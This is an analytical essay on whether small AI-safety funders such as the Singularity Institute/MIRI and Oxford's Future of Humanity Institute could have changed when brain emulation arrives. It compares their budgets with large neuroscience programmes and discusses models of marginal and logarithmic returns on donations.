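# Could small AI safety funders change the date of brain emulation?

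## Brain emulation, its early supporters and the idea of marginal leverage

Brain emulation, also called whole brain emulation, WBE or uploading, is proposed software that would reproduce the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Between about 2008 and 2014, a few people at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, and at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute thought that emulated human minds might be a safer first form of machine intelligence than de novo AI, which engineers design or train without copying a particular brain. The two institutes had very little money, while governments were starting to promise neuroscience on the order of a billion euros or dollars through the European Union's Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative in the United States. It was therefore reasonable to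 ask whether a donor worried about AI could change when emulation arrives, and whether they should try.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the standard definition of the idea, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They took the term "emulation" from computing, where an emulator imitates the low-level workings of another machine. Unlike a simulation, which only has to match outward results, an emulation also has to match the internal causes.

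Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a formal definition. They treated the brain as a system whose state x changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose behaviour O is a function g of that state, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its states also change by f, up to a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, they allowed a looser standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

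*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this more concretely with a hypothetical language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

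It is still unknown how much detail a brain emulation must copy. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules down to quantum interactions, and informally polled the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford about which would be enough. The consensus was levels four to six, which range from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. Any such answer assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level above the atom, finer detail stops mattering to what the brain does, much as a programmer can predict a program's output without modelling the currents in the chip. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible however much donors spend.

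### Computing power, scanning and neuroscience

An emulation needs scanning to capture the brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and computing power to run the model.

Of the technologies emulation requires, computing power needs the least help from emulation funders, because buyers in gaming, business and science already pay for faster machines for their own purposes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons would take around 0.1 petaflop/s (a hundred trillion operations a second), which a single top-end graphics processor can already supply. But the simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, and the processor they use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes. For mammal brains, memory and the speed of the links between processors now limit simulations more than arithmetic speed does.

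The kind of scanning most researchers have in mind destroys the brain. Technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then aligns the pictures and traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. Scanning a mouse brain at ten-nanometre resolution would produce about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data, and a human brain would produce more than two thousand times as much.

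The neuroscience is harder to quantify. Researchers have to work out from an image of a cell what the cell does, how strongly and after what delay. Sandberg and Bostrom stressed that this is a smaller task than understanding the brain. Building an emulation would require knowing the parts and the local rules by which they affect each other, but not why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. They presented this as a hypothesis, and granted that some functional understanding would be necessary in practice, if only to know which data to collect.

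Brain emulation needs computing, scanning and neuroscience, and the last of these to become available, the limiting input, sets the date. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) uses this idea to model the arrival date as T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience). A donor can therefore speed up one input without changing the date of emulation. For example, if scanning would be ready in 2045 and computing in 2060, a grant that brings scanning forward to 2040 would not make emulation arrive any sooner.

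Sandberg and Bostrom argued that if the obstacle is scanning throughput or computing power, extra money can fairly easily buy more microscopes or processors, but that it is less effective at closing gaps in understanding. They also identified areas with few backers outside emulation itself, including the handling of large amounts of tissue, high-volume scanning and the automatic identification of cell types and synapses, and judged that these needed the most support. These areas were a sensible place for a small donor to look in 2008, but they are less neglected now that Google works on the automatic tracing of neurons.

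### Why a connectome is not yet an emulation

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain or piece of brain and the connections between them. Making these maps, which is called connectomics, is the part of brain emulation research with the most visible progress. Researchers have made about ten connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, announced in September 2026 that it and its partners at the HHMI Janelia laboratory had published the complete brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map so far. Mapping of mammal brains is a long way behind. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain at one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is of similar size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and human proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly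 16,000 cells.

Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would not be enough to run an emulation. The best evidence is the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists published in 1986. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote 22 years later, scientists still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically. Simulated worms in simulated surroundings now reproduce some basic behaviours, but the best recordings still capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

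Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains what a connectome leaves out. It can be written as a table in which each entry A_ij gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, but the table doesn't include how strong a synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the neuron on either side. Modellers have to guess these, take them from the literature or fit them to data. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Philip Shiu and colleagues took the simplest approach and gave every neuron in the fly brain identical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one constant, which they found by trial and error. The model still predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, so wiring clearly carries a good deal of information in a fly. Mineault cautions that flies have highly stereotyped brains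 in which wiring drives much of the function, while learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex.

Claims that a fly brain has been fully emulated therefore deserve some care. The Decoder reported, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, that the company Eon Systems had connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body and obtained several behaviours from it. The brain model is based on the *Nature* paper, which treats neurons as identical. The link to the body was new, but Eon had not released it at the time of the report. After hobbyists had set the new male connectome to playing video games, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The hobbyist behind the most popular of these demonstrations had acknowledged that the fly could manage only the one song he had trained it on.

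The gap between mapping a brain and emulating it may even widen for larger brains. Researchers can scan dead tissue for as long as they need, but they can record how neurons behave only in a living animal, and the physical limits on doing that across a whole mammalian brain are severe. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how to infer function from structure in worms, fish and flies, and then apply the method to mammals. Nobody can do this yet. The obstacle is a lack of understanding more than a lack of throughput, and understanding is the input that funding increases least reliably.

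### The two institutes and their hope

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 because Singularity University had acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit, and both organizations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. MIRI kept its mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but gave up its other activities for research (MIRI, 2013).

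The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, in 2005 with money from the donor James Martin. It closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director and sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The 2007 workshop on emulation and the roadmap that came out of it were FHI projects. From about 2009, FHI focused increasingly on the risks of AI. Both institutes and their donors were safety-motivated funders, which here means donors or organisations that spend money mainly to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI.

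Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made the case for emulation coming first in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She argued that a powerful AI with goals of its own could rearrange the world in ways that would kill us, and that there are far more possible goals than human ones. An emulation of a person starts with that person's values, and we already know something from psychology about how people behave. Salamon did not think a world of emulations would be stable, since emulated researchers could go on to design AI themselves, but she thought they might do it more safely. If the leading project had a four-year head start and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years to work on precautions. Her abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe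 AGI?*, mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants expected emulation to be the safer route. The poll shows little beyond what this circle believed. Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, because work on its three inputs also speeds up neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from the brain without being an emulation of anyone.

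### How a small donor reasons

Sandberg writes that FHI had endless worthy topics but few people, so its staff tried to keep to work "where our marginal benefit was greatest".

Marginal leverage is how much an outcome changes for each extra unit of money or effort, given what others already spend. For example, $100,000 may pay for a fifth researcher in a field of four, but it would add only 0.01% to the budget of a billion-dollar programme. This comparison is only suggestive, because leverage depends on results and the fifth researcher may achieve nothing.

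Neglectedness is how little is already being spent on a problem. It matters because spending has diminishing returns. People usually do the most productive work first, so an extra dollar does more where less is spent. If progress on two equally important problems grows with the logarithm of spending, an extra dollar does a thousand times as much for the one that receives a million dollars as for the one that receives a billion. This reasoning depends heavily on how broadly the problem is defined. Neuroscience as a whole is not neglected, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the aims of brain emulation. The reasoning can also fail where a project has a minimum size, since paying a tenth of the price of a scanning facility produces no part of a connectome if the facility never opens.

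The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a charity buys a laboratory a microscope that a government agency would have bought a year later, the laboratory gets the microscope a year earlier and the agency can spend the money it saved on something else. Large public programmes can reduce a grant's counterfactual effect, because somebody else is more likely to have paid anyway, but they can also increase it, because a well-placed small grant might redirect their budgets.

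Differential technological development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, by hastening safer ones or delaying dangerous ones. One example is funding brain scanning in the hope that emulation will arrive before de novo AI. The gap between the two arrival dates is what matters to such a funder, so a grant that brought emulation forward by three years and neuromorphic AI by five would be counterproductive.

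### Three questions

Arguments about funding emulation tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

Whether a small sum can change the date of brain emulation is a factual question about budgets, bottlenecks and what other funders would do. The most important factor is the input that most limits progress. A person can answer the question without an opinion on whether emulation is good.

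The value of changing the date depends on whether earlier or later emulation would be better. Someone may be confident that a clever grant would hasten emulation and oppose it for that reason. If the knowledge needed for emulation leads to neuromorphic AI first, greater leverage makes the grant worse. A funder with that view has reason to worry about neuroscience programmes with billion-scale budgets, or to try to steer them, but the size of these programmes does not settle whether to add to them.

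A grant can move the date of brain emulation in the right direction and still be a mistake if the same money would do more good paying someone to work on the safety of de novo AI. Neglectedness is mostly useful for making this kind of comparison between problems, and can't be used to judge whether hastening emulation is safe.

A funder who gives nothing to brain emulation may believe that the money would make no difference, that it would do harm, or that it would help less than funding another AI safety researcher. All three beliefs lead to the same decision, so the fact that safety-motivated funders mostly stayed out of brain emulation is weak evidence that they did so because neuroscience was already well funded.

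## Budgets of the safety organisations and of the large neuroscience programmes

The Singularity Institute spent $1.3 million in 2012, its last full year under that name. In January 2013 the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with an estimated cost of €1.19 billion. At the average 2013 exchange rate of about $1.33 to the euro, the institute's spending for the year would have paid for three days of the project. This compares the institute's actual spending with funding the project's organisers only hoped to receive, most of which had little to do with emulation.

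### The Singularity Institute

The news organisation ProPublica keeps a database of the annual tax returns, called Form 990, that American charities file. Its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the institute's total revenue and spending from 2010 onwards. Revenue was $914,898 in 2010 and $946,356 in 2011, then rose to $1.63 million in 2012 and $1.72 million in 2013. Spending rose from $644,669 in 2010 to $955,744 in 2011 and $1.31 million in 2012, then fell by almost half to $702,093 in 2013.

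Only part of this revenue came from donations. Contributions came to $1.0 million in 2012 and $1.3 million in 2013, and sales of assets brought in more than $300,000 in each of those years. From 2010 to 2012 the institute also earned between $159,000 and $295,000 a year from its programmes, probably almost all of it from the Singularity Summit. That income nearly disappeared in 2013, after Singularity University acquired the conference. The institute no longer had to pay for the conference either, which probably explains part of the fall in spending.

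ProPublica has no digitised totals for 2008 or 2009. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of the filings, posted on the forum LessWrong, provides some of the missing information. The institute had a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when it seems to have spent money left over from 2007, and it spent less in 2009 than in 2008. It also reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009. Its chief operating officer told Karnofsky (2011), who was interviewing the staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that gross receipts that year were $631,794. The stolen sum was almost a fifth of those receipts, and equal to what the Human Brain Project planned to spend every seven hours.

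A few people supplied most of the money. Three donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. In early 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They estimated that they spent around $500,000 a year. These figures were rough, and the 2010 tax return is a better guide.

The same interview is the best evidence of how the money was used. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and was writing two books on rationality. Michael Vassar, who earned $60,000, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of confusing scientific literatures such as nutrition. Salamon, who earned $36,000, was working with Shulman on getting the group's ideas into academic journals. Visiting fellows, whose programme cost about $15,000 a month, were trying to model what would make an AI friendly and thinking about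 why we see no alien civilisations. Others worked on decision theory or on papers for a conference about general AI. Nobody mentioned emulation, and the closest work to it was some research by the fellows on intelligence augmentation.

So the institute spent close to nothing on emulation apart from some staff time. None of the activities the staff described involved paying for a microscope, a brain scan or a neuroscientist. Salamon and Shulman had thought about emulation, but even if Salamon had worked on nothing else for a year, her salary would have been less than 6% of the institute's spending in 2010.

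Lack of money does not fully explain this. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would allow substantially more work, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it, although a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. In 2013 the institute took in a million dollars more than it spent and ended the year with net assets of $1.8 million, enough for two and a half years at that year's rate of spending. By then the institute could have made a six-figure grant to a connectomics laboratory, though this would have used up a good part of its newly built reserve.

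### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI's income is harder to break down by year because most of it came in multi-year grants. Sandberg lists £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012 and £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 from what is now the Oxford Martin School, £0.9 million from the reinsurance company Amlin for 2013 to 2016, and £760,000 from private donors before 2016. These add up to nearly £4.2 million, or about £380,000 a year over eleven years. The total excludes some research grants, including European Union money for a project on human enhancement.

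For the academic year 2008–09, FHI's annual report recorded about £231,000 in donations and attributed roughly half of the budget to donors, which implies a total of about £460,000. For later years, the best available method is to spread each grant evenly over its term. This gives about £190,000 a year for 2010 and 2011 and about £600,000 a year for 2012 and 2013, excluding private donations.

FHI could not have moved most of this money to emulation. Amlin was paying for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. The Martin School's second grant was for studying long-range technological change, which could reasonably include emulation, but it funded analysis at a university and would not have covered laboratory work. Private donations were the most flexible part of the income, and they averaged only about £70,000 a year.

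Sandberg divides the income by source, not by subject, so any figure for emulation's share is a guess. FHI's output suggests that the share was small. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Its early output on emulation was the 2007 workshop and the roadmap. In 2013 and 2014 Sandberg published papers on the feasibility and ethics of emulation, and another with Peter Eckersley on whether it would be dangerous.

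Even a small project can take up a noticeable share of a small institute's time. If the roadmap took one of FHI's three early researchers four months, it used a ninth of their combined time for that year, which is probably a larger share than the Singularity Institute ever gave to emulation. Like the Singularity Institute, FHI paid people to think and write about emulation, not to scan brains or record their activity.

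### What the Human Brain Project and the American plan were promised

The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the Human Brain Project from its headquarters at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss university. EPFL announced in January 2013, in *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding*, that the project would run from 2013 to 2023 and bring together more than 80 institutions. It estimated the cost at €1.19 billion.

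That figure was an estimate of the project's cost, not a payment or a contract. The partners still had to negotiate a detailed agreement with the European authorities for the first phase, a two-and-a-half-year "ramp-up" ending in mid-2016, and work would not begin until late 2013. Some press coverage made the money sound more certain. *Big Neuroscience*, a Scientific American blog post from February 2013, reported that the project had arranged a billion-euro funding package.

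The Swiss federal government also allocated 75 million Swiss francs (about €60 million) to Markram's laboratory and the national supercomputing centre for 2013 to 2017. The canton of Vaud, where EPFL is based, offered 35 million francs (€28 million) towards a building, which the Rolex Group and other sponsors also agreed to support. EPFL did not specify whether its estimate of €1.19 billion included any of these contributions, so adding them could count the same money twice. Vaud's contribution alone would have covered the Singularity Institute's spending for 28 years at its 2012 rate.

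In February 2013 the *New York Times* reported on a plan to spend perhaps billions of dollars on the Brain Activity Map, the American proposal that became the BRAIN Initiative. The programme had no money yet, and *Scientific American* described the billions as "still a wish that has yet to be granted". Congress appropriates money for federal programmes each year, so a total in a newspaper is a poor guide to what laboratories will receive.

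### How many days the money would have covered

If a safety organisation spends B a year and a neuroscience programme spends P a year, the organisation's money would cover D = 365 × B / P days of the programme. The Human Brain Project's estimated cost, spread evenly over ten years, is €119 million a year, or about $158 million. The table uses the equivalent daily rate, about $434,000, throughout.

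| Year | Singularity Institute / MIRI revenue | Singularity Institute / MIRI spending | Days of the Human Brain Project covered by that spending | FHI income | Neuroscience programmes as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | no digitised total | no digitised total; a deficit | not known | about £460,000 (2008–09) | neither programme exists |
| 2009 | $631,794 (gross receipts) | lower than in 2008 | about 1.5 if it spent all its receipts | no annual total | neither programme exists |
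| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | 1.5 | about £190,000 plus donations | neither programme exists |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | 2.2 | about £190,000 plus donations | neither programme exists |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | 3.0 | about £600,000 plus donations | neither programme exists |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | 1.6 | about £600,000 plus donations | Human Brain Project: €1.19 billion over ten years; American plan: no money as of February |
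| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | 4.9 | about £1 million | Human Brain Project: €119 million a year |
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | 8.4 | new grant of £13.3 million over several years | Human Brain Project: €119 million a year |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | 17.8 | no annual total | Human Brain Project: €119 million a year |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | 15.7 | no annual total | Human Brain Project: €119 million a year |
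| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | 15.0 | closed in April | Human Brain Project: planned term over |

Between 2010 and 2013, each year of the Singularity Institute's spending would have funded the Human Brain Project for between one and a half and three days. Its spending over all four years, $3.6 million, would have funded about eight days. The Singularity Institute and FHI were the two main organisations that had thought about emulation as a safety measure, and the Institute's spending in 2012 plus FHI's income that year would have funded around five days.

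These figures assume that the project receives its full estimated cost at an even rate. If it received half as much, every number of days in the table would double, and the Singularity Institute's best year before 2014 would cover six days instead of three. The same conversion works for any year's appropriation to the BRAIN Initiative. The Singularity Institute's 2012 budget would cover 4.8 days of a programme that spends $100 million a year, or about 23 hours of one that spends $500 million. No plausible revision of the public figures would make the budgets comparable in size.

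The dates explain more about what the safety organisations did than the exact ratio does. Neither programme paid out any money before late 2013, so a safety-motivated funder who decided in 2010 to leave emulation alone could not have been responding to an existing billion-euro simulation project. The Human Brain Project took more than three years to prepare, so a well-informed person might have seen it coming, and neuroscience already received a lot of public money through ordinary research grants. But the two large programmes' spending is a reason for staying out of emulation only from 2013 onwards.

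### How far the gap has narrowed

MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, five times as much as in 2012. The Human Brain Project's planned annual cost was 120 times MIRI's spending in 2012 and about 24 times its spending in 2024. The real change is smaller, because prices have risen since 2013 and the planned cost is not adjusted for inflation. MIRI's revenue has been far less steady than its spending. It took in $25.6 million in 2021, equal to 59 days of the Human Brain Project's planned spending. In 2024 it took in $1.5 million and paid for most of its work out of savings.

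Most of the growth came from a few very large donors. The top contributor listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021. The 2021 gift probably explains much of that year's jump. The second is the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI almost $15 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

Open Philanthropy changed FHI's finances even more. FHI's revenue and spending were both around £1 million a year when Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) announced a grant of £1.6 million, of which FHI planned to put £1 million into its reserves. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* describes a much larger gift in 2018. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity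 Institute* entry. Its grants to FHI and MIRI together came to about $35 million, enough to fund the Human Brain Project for 81 days at its planned rate. Sandberg dates the increase in FHI's funding to the success of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI.

There was also a gap between money promised and money spent at FHI. Sandberg writes that much of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed a freeze. FHI was losing staff even though it had more money than ever before. A comparison of the two fields by grants announced in 2018 would therefore have overestimated what FHI could do with its share. Counting the whole €1.19 billion in January 2013 would likewise have included money that the Human Brain Project did not yet have.

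MIRI and FHI were only ever part of AI safety philanthropy, and they represent it less well now that FHI has closed and other groups have grown. Open Philanthropy also granted $2.6 million over three years for computing at a single laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, which is only slightly less than the Singularity Institute's total spending from 2010 to 2012. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million to the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, to be spent at its president's discretion. The ratio for the whole field must therefore be below 24, but MIRI's accounts alone are not enough to work out how far below.

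Very little of this growth seems to have gone to emulation. Open Philanthropy expected its 2017 grant to FHI to pay for reserves, junior researchers and a biosecurity specialist. Sandberg mentions one later FHI event on emulation, a 2023 workshop held with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit interested in emerging technology. The safety organisations became several times richer but still spent most of their money on other things, which is some evidence that lack of money was not the main reason they spent little on emulation in 2010.

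### Money that was never meant for emulation

The Human Brain Project aimed to gather existing knowledge about the brain and use it to build models on supercomputers. This resembles emulation, except that the goal was to model the human brain in general rather than a particular person's brain. The project also planned medical databases, robots and computers based on the architecture of the brain, and it reserved a substantial part of its budget for outside scientists' own research. A safety-motivated funder who shared Salamon's worry about neuromorphic AI would have considered some of this spending counterproductive.

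The American plan looked less like emulation but may have been more useful for achieving it. Its organisers wanted tools for recording the activity of hundreds to millions of neurons at once, at high speed and over large areas of the brain. One of them, the physicist Michael Roukes, contrasted this with ordinary maps of the brain's wiring, which show its structure but not how its circuits compute. Better recording tools could advance neuroscience, which is the input to emulation that is hardest to buy. They would help research on schizophrenia and depression at least as much, and the scientists involved had uses like these in mind.

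The share of neuroscience spending that helps emulation can reverse the comparison. If that share is s, the formula becomes D = 365 × B / (s × P). With s at 10%, the Singularity Institute's 2012 budget would have covered 30 days of the Human Brain Project's relevant spending. With s at 1%, the relevant spending would have been about $1.6 million a year, and the institute's budget would have covered ten months of it. A donor who spent $1.3 million on emulation would then have increased the relevant spending by more than four-fifths, though that sum was less than 1% of the project's total budget. These values of s are only illustrations, but they show that the €1.19 billion figure doesn't imply that emulation was well funded.

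The same correction applies to the safety organisations, which had salaries to pay and would never have spent their whole income on emulation. If the Singularity Institute had set aside 5% of its 2012 spending for emulation, it would have had about $66,000. That would have matched 15 days of the Human Brain Project's spending on relevant work if 1% of the project was relevant, or a day and a half if 10% was.

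## The view that an extra dollar does more in AI safety than in neuroscience

A donor could choose AI safety over neuroscience because it has less funding. If very few people were working on AI safety and many more were simulating brains, another dollar might achieve more in AI safety, even if emulation would be the safer first form of machine intelligence. Readers of LessWrong were debating this argument in 2010. It may not explain why the Singularity Institute and FHI left emulation to others, because hardly anyone at either institute gave it as their reason.

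### The "Hedging our Bets" exchange

The 2010 LessWrong post "Hedging our Bets" urged people worried about dangerous AI to pursue emulation first. It was fashionable in that circle to fund research on Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute's name for a smarter-than-human machine that benefits society. The post's author admired the goal but thought Friendly AI might be so much harder to build than dangerous AI that nobody would manage it in time. Emulation looked like a shortcut because it copies minds that are already fairly stable and sane. Emulated scientists could then design faster computers and speed up research, probably more gradually than a purpose-built AI would, leaving people more time to intervene if something went wrong.

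The post compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI they believe to be friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few of the thousand turn out to be sociopaths, the others can stop them, but nobody can stop the AI if its makers were wrong. The author therefore preferred emulation even if it was no easier to achieve than an AI believed to be friendly.

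One commenter who agreed with much of the post thought an extra dollar would do more for Friendly AI than for emulation, because quite a few people were already working on emulation and not many on Friendly AI. They gave the example of Blue Brain, Henry Markram's earlier simulation project at EPFL, whose funders included Switzerland, Spain and IBM. They thought Blue Brain alone probably had ten times the funding of the whole Friendly AI field, so a donor should favour emulation only if it offered ten times the benefit. Other commenters doubted that emulations would stay benign. These commenters argued that power corrupts people, and that emulations willing to delete whatever slowed down their copying would soon outnumber the rest.

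Another commenter rejected this rule, arguing that a donor should ask how much good the next dollar does in each field, and that the amount a field already receives is irrelevant if neither has reached diminishing returns. The two commenters disagreed about how progress changes as funding grows, and neither offered evidence about it.

Another reply was that the headcount was correct but the category was questionable, because very little of the money for emulation paid for research on its safety or the policies it would need. Only the two institutes and a few people close to them were working on those questions.

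### The likeliest route and the best use of effort

Carl Shulman, who worked with Salamon on the case for emulation, wrote in a comment on the post that people at both institutes agreed it would probably be better for emulation to arrive before de novo AI, though further analysis might easily change their minds. He was much less sure that hastening emulation was the best marginal project for reducing the risk. He later explained that he had wanted to distinguish the claim that a technology is the most likely route to survival from the claim that it is the best marginal use of effort.

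A little algebra shows why these come apart. Let p be the probability that emulation arrives first, e the chance of a good outcome if it does, and a the chance of a good outcome if de novo AI arrives first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

P = p × e + (1 − p) × a.

A grant that raises p by a small amount Δp improves P by (e − a) × Δp. A grant that makes de novo AI safer, raising a by Δa, improves P by (1 − p) × Δa. Suppose that e is 60%, a is 20% and p is 10%, so that emulation is three times as likely to turn out well. If a million dollars could raise p by 0.001 percentage points, it would improve the overall odds by 0.0004 points. If the same million could raise a by 0.01 points, it would improve the overall odds by 0.009 points, more than twenty times as much. These numbers are invented, and the emulation grant would do much more than the safety grant if a million dollars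 could raise p by 0.1 points instead. A donor needs to estimate both Δp and Δa to choose between the grants, even with a strong preference for emulation.

Shulman listed several things he would want to know before choosing, including which kind of preparation has to start early. A theory of safe AI may take decades of thought that nobody can rush, while governments could set up institutions to manage emulations nearer the time. Or preparation for emulation may have to start earlier, if regulating it requires political influence that takes decades to build.

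He also shared Salamon's worry that work on scanning and neuroscience might lead to neuromorphic AI first. The AI researcher Shane Legg had suggested that neuromorphic AI would arrive well before emulation.

The remaining issue was how much warning each technology would give. When people can see a transition coming, even those with weak incentives will prepare for it. Donors who think unusually far ahead may therefore do more good by working on dangers that arrive with little notice. This is a neglectedness argument based on how much attention a problem will attract later, rather than how much money it receives now. It probably favours AI safety, since the emulation of a mouse would give people some warning before the emulation of a human, though Shulman left the question open.

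None of these issues depends on the size of the neuroscience budget. Someone complained that they pointed in many directions, and Shulman replied that he had not been trying to estimate every parameter in a comment thread. The Singularity Institute responded to the uncertainty by paying for more thinking about emulation. It was raising money at the time for several projects, including an analysis of how AI and emulation would affect each other's risks.

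### The logarithmic model

The ten-to-one rule from the thread is correct if progress grows with the logarithm of spending. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, later argued that progress should roughly follow this pattern in areas made up of many different one-off problems, such as a research field or a range of policy campaigns. If people solve the cheapest problems first and the costs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in money solves about as many problems as the one before. He cited supporting data on drug approvals, quality of life, historical research progress and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more.

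If S is a field's spending and B is the benefit it produces, the model is

B = V × ln(S) + constant,

and the value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, V/S. V measures how much a proportional increase in spending is worth, so that raising the field's budget by 1% adds a benefit of about V/100.

Suppose that AI safety receives $2 million a year, roughly what the Singularity Institute and FHI had between them in 2012, and that brain simulation receives $130 million, somewhat less than the Human Brain Project's planned annual cost. An extra dollar is then worth V_safety / 2,000,000 in AI safety and V_simulation / 130,000,000 in brain simulation. These are equal when V_simulation is 65 times V_safety. A 1% increase in spending costs $20,000 in AI safety and $1.3 million in brain simulation, so the increase in brain simulation has to be worth 65 times as much to be an equally good use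 of a donor's money.

The threshold is lower for a large gift, because the gift uses up some of the best opportunities in the smaller field. A $2 million gift would double the AI safety budget, and the break-even ratio over the whole sum is about 45. The threshold was also lower in 2010, when the Human Brain Project did not exist and the commenter put the ratio at ten.

The model does not help estimate V, which was the subject of the serious disagreement. Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an early donor to AI safety, debated the Singularity Institute's work by telephone and email and published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky argued that research which becomes useful only when society can build general AI is probably wasted, because by then somebody will have tools to produce the same knowledge far more efficiently. Tallinn thought there was a double-digit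 probability of people dying in an AI disaster, and that this justified working on the problem even if the timing was not ideal.

If Karnofsky was right, V_safety might be close to zero, and a small S doesn't help if success would achieve nothing. If V_safety is a hundredth of V_simulation, the extra dollar should go to simulation despite the 65-fold difference in spending. His objection might also count against early work on emulation, since better tools would make that research cheaper later. It therefore weakens the case for spending on either more than it supports one over the other.

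### Diminishing returns and interchangeable money

Taken literally, V/S implies that the first dollar given to an empty field is infinitely valuable. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that the logarithm holds over a reasonable range, and a field that receives $2 million a year may be below that range. A simple correction is to replace V/S with V/(K + S), where K is roughly the level of spending at which diminishing returns begin to matter. If K is $5 million in both fields, the break-even ratio in the example falls from 65 to 19. If K is $50 million, it falls to 3.5. As K increases, the ratio approaches one, which matches the view of the commenter who thought existing funding was irrelevant.

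There is some evidence that the Singularity Institute didn't have many cheap opportunities left to fund, since its staff had no immediate plans for using much more money. Tallinn wanted them to think about how to expand the search for answers, but he said they seemed to have enough money for their current work. An organisation in this position may have a low S because it can't find the right people to hire. An extra dollar would then go into reserves, and its value would depend on how the organisation eventually used it.

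The model describes a field as a collection of separate problems that each bring some benefit when solved. Brain emulation does not fit this description either, because its date depends on the limiting input. Friendly AI might have a similar problem, since a machine designed with most of the theory in place could still be dangerous.

Cotton-Barratt partly answered this by arguing that expected benefits often grow logarithmically even for a single problem, provided nobody knows how hard it is. If a problem is equally likely to need between $1 million and $10 million, between $10 million and $100 million, or between $100 million and $1 billion, each tenfold increase in spending buys the same additional chance of a solution. But the relevant quantity is then total spending on the problem so far, and annual budgets are a poor substitute for that when one field is decades old and the other is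 new.

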